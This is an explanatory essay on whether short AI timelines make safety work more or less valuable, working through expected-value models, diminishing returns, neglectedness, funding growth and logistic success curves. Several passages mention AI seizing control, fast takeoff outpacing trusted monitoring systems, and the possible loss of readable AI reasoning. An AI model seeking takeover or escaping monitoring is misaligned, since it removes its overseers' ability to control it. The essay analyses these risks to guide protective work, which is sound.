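# Do short AI timelines make work on AI's outcome more or less valuable?

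## What does it mean for a short timeline to offer more leverage?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows the date, so a careful timeline is a probability distribution, with some chance of arrival within two years, some in the decade after that, and some much later or never. People who want the arrival to go well have to plan for this range of dates, whether they do technical research on keeping AI under human control, work on laws and treaties, or give money. Since 2014 there has been a small literature on how the date affects the value of such efforts, much of it from Oxford and from the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money). If transformative AI is close, an hour of work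 may matter more because few people will have acted in time, or less because little can produce results before it arrives.

Writers measure AI timelines to different thresholds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the full automation of AI research and development. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) uses roughly human-level general-purpose AI. The essay *Timelines to what?* (2026) proposes dropping capability milestones as the default and asking instead when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. It argues that these decisions are spread over the years before and after any technical milestone, and that some have probably been made already. The choice of threshold can move a date by years, so combining one author's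 probability of a short timeline with another's estimate of impact can mislead.

### Why plans depend on the date

The short, medium and long timelines here are Forethought's three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of the leading American companies of early 2026 very likely builds transformative AI, and the world has changed little since then. Governments and non-software industries have made only limited use of AI. The United States government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists. By 2035, AI at least as capable as that of early 2026 has had about a decade to spread through the economy. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken the earlier front-runners, and there is a substantial chance that China leads. Forethought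 rates China and the United States about equally likely to lead by 2045, when people working on AI safety have had about twenty more years to learn and raise money. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, is probably slower the later it begins.

Some plans are much more valuable on some timelines than on others. Outreach to high-school and college students does much less good on a 2027 timeline than on a 2035 or 2045 one. The same is true of backing a candidate for state office who might later move to a more influential one. A detailed plan for lowering risk with existing techniques is valuable mostly on a short timeline. Oscar Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that policy work inside AI companies can matter even on very short timelines, while work on United States government policy matters on nearly any timeline.

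Direct work on the problem overlaps with work that builds up people, money or knowledge for later. Direct work aimed at 2027 may still leave behind a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if nothing decisive happens that year. Forethought acknowledges this, and also points out that some work that would be useful if AI arrives late can't be postponed without loss.

### Probability times the good done

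Anyone choosing among such plans needs to estimate both how probable each timeline is and how much a given strategy would achieve if that timeline came true. Forethought calls the second quantity leverage. More precisely, leverage is the expected good done by an extra unit of a given kind of work or money if a given timeline is correct. The good is "expected" because a project can fail even when it was planned around the right timeline.

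The value of an action *a* is then a sum over arrival dates:

V(a) = Σ p(t) × G(a, t)

Here p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date t, and G(a, t) is the expected good from action a given that arrival date. When a is one more unit of some kind of work, G is the leverage of that work at date t.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used a two-case version of this, in which AI comes either soon or later. He wrote the value of a little extra work on either problem X as v(X) = p(X) × m(X), where p(X) is the probability of having to face that problem and m(X) is the probability that one more unit of work solves it. Because he only compared these values with each other, he didn't have to weigh an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its prospects) against more ordinary goods. He did treat averting a catastrophe early as worth the same as averting one late, which Forethought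 later disputed. Cotton-Barratt also uses "leveraged" in a different sense from leverage as defined here, to describe strategies that give up direct work today in order to generate more of it later.

Suppose, for illustration, that early arrival has a probability of 20% and late arrival 80%, and a researcher must choose between a project that helps only in the early case and one that helps only in the late case. If each does one unit of good in its own case, the early project has an expected value of 0.2 and the late one 0.8. The early project would have to do four times as much good in its case to match the late one (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If the short timeline offered only three times the leverage, the early project's expected value would be 0.6, and the late project would still be the better choice.

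The odds in the example are close to ones that researchers have held. Cotton-Barratt gathered eight estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after they had discussed the question, and the median ratio of the probability of "soon" to that of "later" was 0.22. At that ratio, the two projects have equal expected value if the early one would do about 4.5 times as much good as its rival. At the highest estimate, 1.7, the early project would need to do only about 0.6 times as much good. People who agreed about leverage could therefore have disagreed about which project to choose.

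Most real projects do some good in both cases, which changes how much good the early project must do to tie with the late one. If the early project also does half a unit of good when AI comes late, it needs only two units in the early case, since 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If instead the late project does one unit of good in both cases, the early project needs five. Much of the disagreement over short and long timelines is about how well work aimed at one date carries over to another. In principle, as Delaney notes, one should weight an action's effect in each timeline by how likely that timeline is, so asking which timeline to "focus on" is a shortcut.

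Multiplying each period's probability by its leverage and rescaling the results to 100% gives a leverage-weighted distribution. With the same figures, threefold leverage in the early case turns 20 and 80 into 60 and 80, or 43% and 57% after rescaling. *Timelines to what?* does this for four periods, starting from the share of important decisions that falls in each. The rescaled numbers are weights for a decision, so a researcher who gives early arrival a weight of 43% still believes it has a 20% chance of happening.

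### Likely, valuable, urgent

Arguments for urgency often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that transformative AI will probably come soon. The second, the claim about leverage, is that an extra unit of work does more good if transformative AI comes soon than if it comes late. The third is that people should do the work now rather than later.

Someone could be sure that AI research will be fully automated within a year and still think outsiders have almost no leverage, because she is equally sure that a few executives will settle everything that matters in that year. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, called the early scenarios relatively unlikely but argued that people might still be underinvesting in them. He also saw why this is hard to act on. Someone might rightly give early AI a 1% chance, but in most of the other 99% of cases the work would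 look like a waste of time in hindsight, so it is a lot to ask anyone to spend twenty years on it.

The claim about the calendar can hold even when the expected date is far away. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, supposed that most of the risk from AI lay something like 25 to 35 years ahead. He still wanted people to start right away on finding out which risks deserve attention and on building a movement that would supply more labour later, but he thought most research on specific risks should wait.

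Knowing how much leverage a scenario offers also doesn't settle when to act within it. A donor who thinks her money would do the most good if AI arrives in 2035 may still have reason to hold on to it until 2033. The two questions are most closely linked for very short timelines, because a donor who waits will soon have missed the chance to act before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt's abstract recommends both earlier work and work on risks that might come early in a single sentence. He then treats when to do different kinds of work and which risks to work on as separate questions.

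### The total and the next unit

Leverage is also easy to confuse with the total good that people could achieve in a scenario. In a made-up example, a hundred researchers working until the deadline under a short timeline raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 20%, while three thousand under a long timeline raise it from 10% to 70%. The total improvement is six times as large under the long timeline, but the average researcher contributes only 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.1 under the short one. Someone deciding whether to become researcher number 101 or number 3,001 cares about what one more researcher adds, which will be less than the average if the most useful tasks are done first.

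Having fewer researchers raises the leverage of each only if their work can still affect the outcome. If the hundred researchers in the short scenario could raise the chance of a good outcome only from 10% to 10.5%, each would contribute 0.005 percentage points, and both the total and the average contribution would be higher in the long scenario.

The same care applies to the argument that short timelines offer more leverage because the risk of AI seizing control is higher under them. Forethought reports this argument and then qualifies it. A higher risk increases the amount of risk that all the work together could remove, but how much one more researcher would remove is a separate question. The total does matter directly to a government or a very large foundation, because its contribution may be big enough to change the value of additional work.

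### Few hands, few years

One intuition is that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people will have time to contribute. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, nearly everyone who will work on the problem before then is already working on it, and there are not many of them. Cotton-Barratt observed that many people will be in a position to reduce late risks, whereas only those at work today can reduce early ones. In a small field, each person contributes a large share of the whole effort, and somebody else is less likely to have had the same idea a year later anyway. *Timelines to what?* summarizes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's arguments for this view. Given more time, many more people, including world leaders, will probably turn to the problem, and existing efforts will have longer to produce results. If the date is close, those who act now probably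 also know which companies, techniques and politicians they will have to deal with. An hour spent today on the problems of 2045 has to compete with two decades of work by others who will know more.

The same short timeline also rules out work that takes years. A student who starts a doctorate this autumn would not finish it in time. A new organisation may spend most of the interval finding an office and hiring staff, and a treaty that nobody has drafted would not be in force. Forethought expects that people concerned with AI safety would be fairly rich by the end of 2027 but would have been unable to spend most of their money effectively. Being one of the few people working on a problem is no advantage if there is nothing so few can do. With more years, an hour spent today could train somebody who goes on to train others. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the effective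 altruism movement's EA Forum, makes the related point that working now on the capacity to meet future risks might increase the total effort, and that the risks that emerge later might be larger.

The cases for more and for less leverage both rest on the shortage of time. Fewer other people have time to contribute, so each contribution is a larger share of the total, but each also has less time to grow into something bigger. Which effect is larger depends on how fast returns fall as work accumulates and on how much work it takes to change anything at all. The answer is probably different for a senior researcher inside an AI company than for a first-year undergraduate.

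### From twenty years to two

The debate began in 2014 with an essay by Ord, which asked when each kind of work is most valuable and largely took the distance of the risk as given. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt added uncertainty about the date, with a model that weakly favoured more work on early scenarios. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, asked readers *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* His own timelines had been getting shorter, he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities, and he wanted general reasons, apart from the probabilities, to favour one sort of plan. He gave neglect as an example and said he was very unsure how the considerations balanced. A 2023 list on the EA Forum sorted the considerations into those for short timelines, those for long ones and those that depend on the person,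 and moderately favoured short timelines overall. The 2026 exchange began in January, when Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought argued, in a note they described as rough, that the answer depends on the kind of work and the resource. Ord argued that planners should hold broad timelines, meaning a wide distribution over dates rather than a single favourite. Greenblatt defended the view that short timelines offer more leverage. Delaney agreed with Ord about breadth and tentatively suggested focusing on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning those around the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

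The meaning of "soon" has changed since 2015. Cotton-Barratt used it then to mean within two decades, which covers both the short and medium scenarios in Forethought's note. Counted from January 2026, two decades would cover even Forethought's long timeline of 2045. In the recent exchange, a short timeline means two or three years. A 2015 argument for working on "AI soon" therefore doesn't by itself support working on the scenario where AI arrives in 2027. Twenty years is enough time to train a researcher from scratch and found an institute, while two years mostly suits people who already know the field.

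## Does each unit of work count for more when there is less time?

Each contribution may seem to count for more when fewer people have time to make one. This is an argument from neglectedness, which means how little total work a problem will have received by the time people need the solution. The argument has two premises: work on making AI go well has diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less than the one before, and people will have done less of this work in total if AI arrives early.

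The value of an extra unit of work depends on how much work people will have done by the deadline, rather than how much they have done so far. Suppose a researcher spends this year on a problem that nobody needs to solve until 2045. If she had done something else, others would still have done the most useful tasks by then, and only the least useful task they would otherwise have finished would be left undone. Her year is worth roughly as much as that task, even though she was among the first to start. With a deadline in 2027, people would finish far fewer tasks, and the last one they finished would probably matter more.

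### How fast returns fall

How much more the early unit is worth depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the thousandth researcher achieves 99% as much as the hundredth, neglectedness hardly matters. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposed a rule of thumb for one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. His Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty* (2014), covers the same material.

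He assumes that each such problem has a difficulty, D. Work adding up to less than D achieves nothing, and work adding up to D solves the whole problem. Nobody knows D in advance. As a rough test of this ignorance, he suggests that one should be at most 30% confident that D lies in any given tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years.

Someone this unsure should spread her probabilities fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt approximates this by treating every doubling as equally likely to contain D, so that D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 10,000 and 20,000. If d₁ is the lowest plausible difficulty and d₂ the highest, the chance that a total of x units is enough is

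P(x) = ln(x / d₁) / ln(d₂ / d₁)

and the chance added by one more unit is the slope of that curve:

P′(x) = 1 / (x × ln(d₂ / d₁))

For any given problem, ln(d₂ / d₁) is fixed, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x. If the total, x, is ten times as large, the next unit is worth a tenth as much.

Suppose solving a safety problem would take somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. A total of 1,000 researcher-years then gives a 25% chance of success, 10,000 gives 50% and 100,000 gives 75%. One more researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 0.011 percentage points when the total is 1,000, but by only about 0.0011 when the total is 10,000.

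The 1/x rule also holds for another distribution Cotton-Barratt considers, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed this distribution for the problem of building general-purpose AI. If x units of work have failed to solve the problem, the chance that the next unit will solve it is again a constant divided by x.

The rule depends, however, on not knowing how much work a task will take. A task that includes 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work cannot be finished with fewer. If people know a slow method that is sure to work after 100,000 units, much of the probability of finishing is concentrated at that point. Parts of AI safety may be like this. Securing a company's computers against theft takes a fairly predictable amount of engineering, so the rule probably fits it less well than it fits research into how AI systems form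 goals.

### Cotton-Barratt's first model

In his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt used the 1/x rule to compare two problems: S, making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years, and L, making it safe if it arrives 20 to 70 years ahead. He needed an estimate of m(X), the probability that one more unit of work solves problem X, and took it to be proportional to n(X)/r(X). Here r(X) is the total work that X will receive before people need the solution, counting only work that turns out to be relevant. The other quantity, n(X), is the relevance of a unit of work done now, which is likely to be lower for a distant problem because its details are harder to foresee. Multiplying by the probability of facing each problem gives

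v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The likelihood ratio, p(S)/p(L), is below 1 for anyone who thinks AI will probably come later. The relevance ratio, n(S)/n(L), is above 1 if today's work suits early AI better. The resource ratio, r(L)/r(S), measures how much more neglected the early problem is. If the later problem will receive ten times as much work, an extra unit of work on it is worth a tenth as much, so this ratio multiplies the relative value of work on early AI by ten.

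A fuller version of the model in the appendix adds a ratio comparing how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt left the ratio out of the main model because it can't be very large. Even if the plausible difficulties span six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the answer changes only by a factor of two.

For the likelihood ratio, Cotton-Barratt used the eight estimates from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also collected five estimates of each of the other ratios there, this time without discussion.

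| Ratio | What it compares | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI soon and later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of work done now | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |

The medians multiply to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even after accounting for early AI being less likely. Without the likelihood ratio of 0.22, it was worth 15 times as much, mostly because of the resource ratio of 10.

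Cotton-Barratt didn't multiply the extreme estimates together, but doing so shows how uncertain the answer is. The lowest estimates give 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which makes later work about eight times as valuable. The highest give 1.7 × 3 × 30, which makes early work about 150 times as valuable as later work. Probably nobody held all three of the lowest estimates or all three of the highest, so this range overstates how much the researchers disagreed.

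A gentler test keeps the median likelihood ratio and pairs each of the five relevance estimates (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3) with each of the five resource estimates (1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30). Early work is more valuable in 19 of the 25 pairs. Five of the six exceptions use the resource estimate of 1.4, from someone who expected the later problem to receive hardly more work than the early one. The case for early work therefore depends heavily on the assumption that later problems will receive several times as much work.

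Cotton-Barratt thought the models gave solid reason to believe that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good project on one will often be better than a typical project on the other. He also warned that using a different person's estimates could reverse the result. His first model assumes that work done today doesn't change how much other people do. In his second model, today's work attracts more work later, and work on later AI came out somewhat more valuable.

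### A field of many problems

The 1/x rule was for a single problem, but AI safety consists of many. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole field can follow the same rule if the difficulties of its problems vary over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are as valuable on average as easier ones, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. Suppose the field has as many problems that take about 1,000 units of work as problems that take about 100, and people start with the easiest. The harder group takes ten times as much work and yields the same total benefit. Each doubling of the work done so far then produces about the same amount of progress, as with a single problem.

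Returns fall more slowly if people work on all the problems at once. Cotton-Barratt modeled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total work rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the 1/x rule. He doubted that many real fields behave this way, because a growing field usually finds new questions, while in the spreadsheet effort gets more concentrated as problems run out. With 200 problems instead of 100, the value fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the 1/x rule.

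Still, the difference could decide the question. If the value of a unit of work falls by a factor of 1.4 each time the total amount of work doubles, it is roughly proportional to 1/√x, where x is the total. Ten times as much later work then makes an early unit about 3.2 times as valuable, instead of ten times. Multiplying this by the other two medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1.05, so the advantage of early work almost disappears. Cotton-Barratt noted that his models' results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If returns increase before they diminish, the first premise is false for the early stretch of work.

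### Will later problems receive more work?

The other premise is that more time means more work. Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected in this sense. With more years, governments, philanthropists and other institutions can notice the risk and spend more on it. On longer timelines, takeoff is also expected to be slower, which would give them time to react after it has begun, and people may be able to set large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on safety while those systems are still under control.

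How much more each unit of work counts when there is less time depends on how fast the total amount of work grows. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. As an illustration, if the total work ever done on AI safety grew at those rates, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, and 5.6 to 56 times as large at the end of 2045.

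The multiples for 2035 are well below the median of 10 from 2015, when the researchers compared the next two decades with the five decades after that. Suppose someone thinks 2027 is a fifth as likely as 2035 and that her work would be equally relevant to both. Under the 1/x rule, neglectedness would lead her to favour 2027 only if the total grew by more than about 22% a year.

Growth could also stop. Forethought's 2035 scenario allows for a brief AI winter, a period in which progress stalls and investors lose interest, and Forethought acknowledges that the effective altruism movement might fizzle out or lose its money. After a long enough winter, those who had warned of danger might look foolish and researchers might move to other fields. Neglectedness would then be high if AI arrived very early, lower if it arrived while interest was strong, and high again if it arrived after most people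 had stopped preparing. Earlier work would remain, but much of it would no longer be relevant if the eventual AI systems were of a different kind.

Even a modest chance of such a collapse weakens the case for early work. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of a unit of work depends on 1/r, so we should average 1/r over the possible futures, which gives a lot of weight to futures in which few people are working. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the later problem receives ten times as much work as the early one, and a 20% chance that it receives the same amount. On average it receives 8.2 times as much, but a unit of later work is worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 of an early unit, so the effective resource ratio is about 3.6. With the other medians unchanged, the overall advantage of early work falls from 3.3 to about 1.2.

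### The field in 2026

The field has grown quickly. By rough counts, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Of the 2025 total, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. Some of the increase may come from more complete counting. The totals leave out many academics and company employees who do similar work under another name, and include some people whose employers mostly do other things. The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, close to the rate at which the choice between 2027 and 2035 was evenly balanced in the example above.

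These numbers are still small for a technology on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She compared spending on safety roles to a rounding error next to what the companies spend on making their systems more powerful.

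Published research has grown faster than the headcount. An automated sorting of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences classed 0.3% of them as AI safety in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with only about 16% in 2026. Most of the growth now comes from researchers outside the dedicated organisations, as the neglectedness argument would predict for a field that is becoming better known. But a paper counts towards r(X) only to the extent that it is relevant to the problem people will face, which the sorting didn't measure.

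Funding has grown fastest. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists 13 funders' giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The totals are about $0.57 billion and $1.85 billion, a more than threefold rise. That probably overstates the growth, because some grants are counted twice when one funder gave the money to another, one large funder has no 2025 figure, and the 2026 column is mostly targets and estimates. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

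More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder. Manifund says this money is for catastrophic risks in general, while *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives about the same figure for AI alone. It is safer to compare only what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That was $168 million in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and $351 million in 2025, according to Manifund, slightly more than double.

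Such growth doesn't cut the value of the next unit of work to a third. The x in the 1/x rule is all the relevant work done by the deadline, including work from earlier years, and one year's grants fund only part of it. A grant also counts only once it has led to work, which can take a while when there are few people to assess proposals and few to hire.

### Are short timelines still neglected?

An extra researcher preparing for advanced AI to arrive in 2027 now joins a larger effort than she would have two years ago, so her contribution is probably smaller. She may still make more difference than she would by preparing for 2035, because the new money and staff may add even more to the total effort by then.

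A made-up example shows how this depends on whether the surge lasts. Suppose people have done 10 units of relevant work by the end of 2026 and would otherwise do 2 more each year. The total would be 12 by the end of 2027 and 28 by the end of 2035, a ratio of 2.3. If attention permanently doubles the yearly amount, the totals become 14 and 46, and the ratio rises to 3.3, so the early deadline becomes more neglected relative to the late one. If the doubling lasts only through 2027, the totals are 14 and 30, and the ratio falls to 2.1. The 2026 surge therefore weakens the comparative case for short timelines only if it is temporary or if the new work is mostly aimed at early AI.

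Some evidence suggests that support for AI safety work will last. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research on AI agents in Britain. A month earlier the German investor Jan Beckers had committed €50 million over three to seven years, according to Manifund. Most of that support would arrive after 2027. The wider public's interest may also keep growing. The July 2026 version of the *AI safety funder bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders had all been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. If those donors come later, their money will add mostly to the totals for later dates.

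Other new money is aimed at the next few years. Coefficient Giving said it was expanding because transformative AI may arrive soon, and in September it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, has announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another for security risks before they release new systems. Such funding raises r(S) directly, provided the organisations can produce something before the deadline.

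Public statements are harder to count. An open letter signed by employees of AI companies, or a voluntary accord signed by governments and companies, may change what companies do, but signing one is not itself safety work. These statements make short timelines less neglected if they lead a company to move engineers onto safety this year, or a government to hire inspectors. But most of their effect could come years later, if they persuade students and officials to take the subject seriously. They would then add more to the amount of safety work done in 2035 than in 2027.

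Neglect also varies widely between tasks. Of the 2,328 safety papers from the three conferences since 2019, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and only nine were on control, the work of preventing harm even from a system that is trying to cause it. Conference papers are a poor guide to the whole field, since much of the work on control appears elsewhere. But someone deciding what to do before 2027 might learn more from a count of the people already working on her problem than from a count of everyone in AI safety.

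## Can there be too little time for work to change the outcome?

Under the 1/x rule, the earliest work on a problem is always worth the most. The rule doesn't hold for a researcher who is confident that a solution will take at least 5,000 researcher-years. If people will put in only 1,000 before a 2027 deadline, her extra year adds almost nothing, even though few others are working on the problem. The value of an extra year of work can rise before it falls, and a short timeline may end while that value is still close to zero.

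Returns also rise when success depends on several things at once, because improving the odds of one matters more when the others are likely. In a made-up case, a good outcome requires both a method for keeping advanced AI under control and a company willing to pay for it, and each has an independent 20% chance. Research that raises the first chance to 30% lifts the overall chance from 4% to 6%. If the company were 80% likely to pay, the same research would add eight percentage points instead of two. Forethought likewise advises people estimating their leverage to ask how likely others are to solve the remaining problems the result depends on.

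### The success curve

A success curve relates the total amount of preparation to the probability that the arrival of transformative AI goes well. If returns rise and then fall, the curve has the shape of a stretched S. It is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. A convenient formula for this shape is the logistic function:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the total preparation, x₀ is the amount that gives an even chance of success, and k determines how steep the curve is. The value of one more unit of work is the slope:

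P′(x) = k × P × (1 − P)

P is the default chance of success, without the extra unit of work. On this curve, each unit of work multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by the same factor. A project that raises the odds by a tenth moves a 50% chance to about 52.4%, but a 2% chance only to about 2.2%.

| Default chance of success | P × (1 − P) | Slope compared with the steepest point |
|---|---|---|
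| 2% or 98% | 0.0196 | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |

If the default chance is 50% when AI comes early and 90% when it comes late, an extra unit of work does about 2.8 times as much good in the early case. If the default chance is 2% early and 50% late, the extra unit does about 13 times as much good in the late case. People who agree about the curve can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the default odds. The early case has more leverage whenever its default chance is closer to 50%. Against a late case at 80%, that means any early chance between 20% and 80%. (All this treats success as equally valuable whenever it comes, which Forethought disputes.)

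The plain logistic formula leaves out the diminishing returns behind the neglectedness argument. We can restore them by assuming that each doubling of total work, rather than each unit, multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The slope is then proportional to P(1 − P)/x, where x is total work. If the late case receives ten times as much work, its 13-fold advantage shrinks to about 1.3, and extra work is worth more in the early case once the early case's default chance of success passes about 2.6%. If the late case receives only three times as much work, which is closer to what past growth rates suggest for 2035 compared with 2027, that threshold rises to about 9%. So the objection can defeat the neglectedness argument, but only for people who are quite pessimistic about early AI.

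They also have to be confident in their pessimism. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the early case stands at 2% and a 20% chance that it stands at 50%, she should average the two slopes, weighted by those probabilities. The late case is then only about 3.8 times as steep as the early one, even before she allows for neglectedness. Nobody has measured the real curve, and it may not be logistic, but the calculation shows how much a small chance that the early case isn't hopeless can matter.

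### Is the risk higher if AI comes soon?

Forethought thinks the risk of AI seizing control is quite likely lower on longer timelines. More years would allow more spending on prevention, and researchers could draw on another 8 to 18 years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Takeoff would probably be slower too, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more of them, and companies will probably automate the software work, which feeds back fastest, before the rest. Second, if each improvement is hard to make, progress will be slow both before and after AI takes over the research.

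A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because the most practical plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to help train stronger ones, monitor them and protect important computers from attack. If capabilities rise quickly, the trusted systems may be too far behind to do this well.

*Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, treats the speed of takeoff as central to the dispute over AI risk. On the fast view, automating AI research leads within months to vastly superhuman AI, which then produces centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical production of its own hardware, and the world changes beyond recognition over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried expect no takeoff at all. She agrees that a slower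 takeoff probably goes with a longer timeline, but notes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to forecast a milder kind of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), one further from superintelligence. Some forecasts of AGI next year therefore don't imply a dangerous takeoff that soon.

On the other hand, today's training methods may be unusually safe. Developers first train current systems on human writing, which teaches the systems a great deal about what people value and makes it easier to train them to act accordingly. Forethought contrasts this with a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. If superintelligence arrives by 2027, it will probably come from current methods, whereas by 2045 less safe methods may have replaced them. Toby Ord pointed to a related advantage in an interview with Wiblin (2026): current systems reason in writing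 that people can read, which he considers an extraordinary and unexpected piece of luck for safety. This might not last even on a short timeline, since companies could give up readable reasoning for better performance.

Developers' plans also rely on having some time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets priorities for a frontier AI company.

The paper proposes putting off work on some risks until there is more evidence about them. It predicts that people will see those risks coming in time to respond, as long as safety research speeds up alongside AI. A fast takeoff makes it harder for safety research to keep up.

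Short timelines do look riskier on balance, but that alone doesn't settle whether they give work more leverage. The slope of the curve more than doubles if early arrival lowers the default chance of success from 90% to 70%, but almost vanishes if the chance drops from 50% to 2%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s without preparation, regulation could be chaotic and companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. It also warns that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any level of spending.

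### Fighting fires and playing to your outs

Greenblatt thinks that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, which is one of his reasons for focusing on short timelines. He adds that this depends on his views about how large the risk is and which kinds of work have the most leverage. The success curve implies that his claim holds for someone who thinks things will probably go well if AI comes late and could go either way if it comes early, but not for someone who thinks early AI is almost certain to end in disaster.

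Delaney describes a version of the argument for optimists, which he calls "firefighting". If AI will probably go well, much of the remaining danger may come from AI arriving unusually early. For example, if early AI is 20% likely and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, while late AI is 80% likely and carries a 5% risk, then 60% of the total risk comes from the early case.

The advice for pessimists goes back to *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and written by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, Amber has invested in a company that wants to build trading drones, whose boss sees no reason to worry about people tricking the drones out of their money. She hopes that some advice might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that effort multiplies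 the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might make success five times as likely and bring them to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. For a project that starts with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

Yudkowsky later applied the same curve to humanity's survival. In a 2022 April Fools' Day post, he suggested that people aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the log odds of survival even if the probability stayed close to zero. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the goal but found the slogan depressing. He proposed "playing to your outs", a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she just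 tries to limit the damage, so she should work out which draws could save her and plan for one of them.

Ladish warned against staking everything on one unlikely scheme. He wrote that people would first have to find real outs, and might spend most of their time looking for them. He also said that the phrase doesn't justify reckless or violent plans, most of which wouldn't work anyway. The analogy is weakest on its most important point, finding outs, because a card player knows what is in her deck, while nobody has a list of the ways AI could still go well.

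Delaney applies the idea to timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect that if humanity survives, it will be because AI came late. She might therefore do more good by preparing for late AI. If early and late arrival are equally likely, and humanity's chance of survival is 2% with early AI and 50% with late AI, then AI comes late in about 96% of the cases in which humanity survives. A 2022 model of spending on AI safety contains a similar "wager" on long timelines.

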